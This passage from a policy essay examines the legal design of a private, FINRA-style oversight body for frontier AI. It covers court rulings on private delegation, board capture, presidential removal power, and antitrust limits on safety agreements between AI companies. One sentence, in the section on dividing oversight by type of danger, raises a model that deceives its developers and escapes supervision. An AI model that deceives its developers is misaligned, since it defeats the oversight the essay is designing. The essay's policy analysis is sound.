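| Writing standards | Lawful if an agency can reject and rewrite them |
| Testing models, auditing companies and accrediting auditors | Safe if an agency makes the binding decision; doubtful if a private verdict alone keeps a model off the market |
| Collecting voluntary incident reports | Safe |
| Demanding records and searching premises | The Sixth Circuit allows it and the Fifth does not |
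| Imposing fines | The same split; an agency's approval before the fine takes effect would help |
| Expelling a company or blocking a release | Probably unlawful unless an agency reviews the case first |

Public agencies face limits too. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that anyone the SEC seeks to fine for fraud has a right to a jury trial. An AI agency may therefore need to go to court to impose some of its larger fines.

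None of these rulings restricts a purely voluntary body such as SAFA, because it uses no government power.

### Two readings for AI

In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that the Constitution leaves room for private experts but presents their supporters with a dilemma. If the government supervises an AI body loosely, courts may find that private people are exercising public power. If it supervises the body closely, approvals and appeals bring back the delays that the body was supposed to avoid. The abstract of Frazier's paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), accepts that the government lacks expertise and moves slowly, but warns that supporters of private oversight may not fully acknowledge its past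 failures or the constitutional barriers.

His solution is several small private bodies instead of one large one. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum for all the tests. Agencies would make or review every coercive decision.

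Matching each power to the supervision it needs is sensible, and it fits the court rulings well. Dividing the work by type of danger is harder to justify. The same few companies would have to deal with several bodies competing for the same scarce experts. A model that deceives its developers might also go unsupervised, because no existing agency is responsible for that danger. A single body with separate teams could specialize just as well under one agency. Frazier also admits that companies might look for the most lenient body.

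The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free enterprise, rejects the idea of a FINRA-like regulator for AI. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional under the Appointments Clause, and that a copy of it for AI would be too. The clause requires the president to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them, while Congress can let the president, a court or a department head appoint junior ones. FINRA's officials enforce federal law but were not appointed in any of these ways.

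Courts have mostly disagreed so far. The Fifth Circuit struck down the horse-racing authority's enforcement powers, but held that the clause does not cover the authority's directors because it is a private body. The court relied on a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railroad. Under that precedent, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by a special law, for public purposes, and permanently keeps the right to appoint most of its directors.

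Morgan's side replies that anyone who permanently exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer, whoever employs them. The Reason Foundation's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* and Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (2026) both make this argument. It is a serious argument, because otherwise Congress could avoid the Appointments Clause by giving the work to a corporation. The Supreme Court could still adopt this position.

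Even then, Congress could fix the problem by having a supervising agency appoint the AI body's directors, as the SEC already does for the five members of the PCAOB, the board that inspects accounting firms. The directors would have a stronger claim to public consent, but politicians could replace them more easily. A body that only tested models and gave advice would probably not need this change.

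### Capture and the board

Companies can capture an overseer without bribing anyone. The overseer's staff may hope to work for the companies later, or may learn most of what they know about AI from the companies' engineers and gradually adopt their view of the risks. Companies that can choose the overseer's members can pick people who already share that view.

In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, the private body that publishes the National Electrical Code, voted on whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe had signed up 230 people as new members and brought them to the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had not broken the association's rules, but the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of them in 1988.

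An AI body would be easier to capture than FINRA because it would have so few members. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by Joseph Hoefer, who works at a lobbying firm, contrasts FINRA's thousands of member firms with an AI body that might begin with a handful. Large and small brokerages often want different rules, so they partly keep each other in check, but six AI companies might easily all want the same lenient test.

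FINRA's main protection is that public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board. This protection is weaker than it seems because the board itself appoints the public governors. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions worries about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift accordingly.

A bare majority of public members is also fragile. If an AI body had a board of 13 with seven public members and six from the companies, the companies would need to persuade only one public member to win a vote. If the companies held three seats, they would have to persuade four of the other ten members.

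If the supervising agency appointed seven or more of the 13 members, courts might treat the body as part of the government. To avoid this, the agency could appoint six members, scientific and consumer organizations could choose four, and the companies could elect three. No one group would have a majority, and the body would probably remain private.

Letting company members vote on cases about their rivals would also be legally risky. A claim that the horse-racing authority's directors were regulating their own competitors failed only because the challengers had not shown that the directors had a financial interest. There are so few AI companies that a member's financial interest in a rival's case would be obvious.

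Even when members can't withhold funding, they can challenge it in court. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky found the horse-racing authority's fee formula unlawful after the operators of the Kentucky Derby and the Belmont Stakes sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026). The authority had based the fees on each state's total prize money. Companies would have much less room to challenge an AI charge if Congress wrote the formula into law.

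Distrust of industry bodies crosses party lines. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, attacked the White House accord. Hoefer cites a conservative case for abolishing bodies like FINRA as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The lawyer for an association of racehorse owners and trainers complained that "a small number of industry elite" controlled everyone else. These critics all object that the people in charge answer mainly to an industry or part of one.

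Hoefer supports an AI body but would make its powers expire after five years unless Congress renewed them, which would let elected representatives reconsider the arrangement regularly. Congress often fails to act, though, so companies that disliked the body might only need to block a vote to end its powers. A better rule would transfer the body's work to the supervising agency if Congress did nothing.

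### Protection from presidents

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the FTC without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overruled a 1935 decision that courts had used to protect members of many other agencies from dismissal. The Federal Reserve kept its independence, according to Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*.

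This strengthens Thomas's argument, in his proposal for an AI body, that a private board would be steadier than an agency. The financial regulators provide some evidence. SEC chairmen have repeatedly replaced the PCAOB's leaders, whereas Robert Cook, who became FINRA's chief executive in 2016, kept his job through all three changes of president. The SEC can remove a FINRA governor only for serious failings, such as abusing their authority.

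But protecting a board from a bad president also stops a good president from removing it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that officials who can be dismissed remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Opponents of the horse-racing authority had already applied this reasoning to private bodies. NCLA (2024), a group that brings cases against federal regulators, argued in a brief that giving such bodies executive power "fatally undermines constitutional accountability".

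A private board also has less protection than Thomas suggests. The courts accept rules written by private bodies because an agency can overrule them. The president can dismiss the agency's head, so a president who wanted a dangerous model on the market, or a rival's model off it, could work through the agency. The board could argue and perhaps cause delay, but it could not stop the agency from overruling it.

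The protection would be most useful for measurement. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. A president would find it harder to silence private testers who had found that a model could help make a virus. The agency could still approve the model, but the public would know the result unless it was secret. Testers need protection from presidents because they publish facts, but officials who decide how much risk everyone runs should still be removable. A law could protect the testers by guaranteeing their funding and their right to publish.

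### When rivals agree on safety

A voluntary body avoids most of these constitutional problems but faces more risk from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Good intentions are a weak defense. The professional society for American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

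The danger for AI companies depends on what they agree to do:

- Warning each other about a way around a safeguard is probably lawful. So is developing a common test, as long as each company still decides for itself when to release its models and what to charge.
- Promising that nobody will release a model until it passes the test is riskier, because the promise can keep products off the market. A court would probably weigh the safety benefits for customers against the harm to competition.
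- Agreeing to slow down development for six months is the most dangerous. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to produce less without considering the reasons for them.

Both the government and customers can sue, and customers who win receive three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers showed that a slowdown had cost them each $5 a month for six months, their losses would total $300 million and the companies would owe them $900 million.

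On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's public call for coordination, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The case looks weak if the only evidence is public statements, because several executives can favor a slowdown without agreeing with each other to carry one out. Still, such a case is expensive to defend, and careful lawyers may tell companies to avoid even harmless meetings.

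Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman is largely right about shared tests and warnings, which companies can begin now, but Amodei has the better case if companies want to delay releases together or punish a member that breaks the rules.

A broad antitrust exemption would be dangerous because companies could use a safety body to run a cartel. Members could write a standard that only they could afford to meet, or agree to delay a feature that none of them wanted to pay for. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

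The companies have several options short of an exemption. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue, though that would not stop subscribers from suing. The department and the FTC could also issue general guidance, as they did in 2014 when they said that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law if the sharing was properly designed.

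A 2004 law offers more protection to organizations that write standards. If they notify the government of their work, courts must consider the benefits of that work, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. To qualify, an organization must have open and balanced procedures, which would give SAFA a reason to let open-model developers take part. But the law does not protect an organization's member companies.

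The Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggested using, protects companies that follow a government-sponsored agreement. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let firms coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The attorney general must first find that no approach less harmful to competition would work, so the Act would suit a temporary agreement to delay dangerous models better than a permanent regulator.

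A body that a public agency actually supervises may not need a separate antitrust exemption. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas broker sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to his firms without giving him a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that order. In 1975 the Court barred investors from bringing an antitrust suit over the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them. An AI law should follow this pattern by protecting companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a rule the agency has approved, while still allowing suits over any other private agreements they make.
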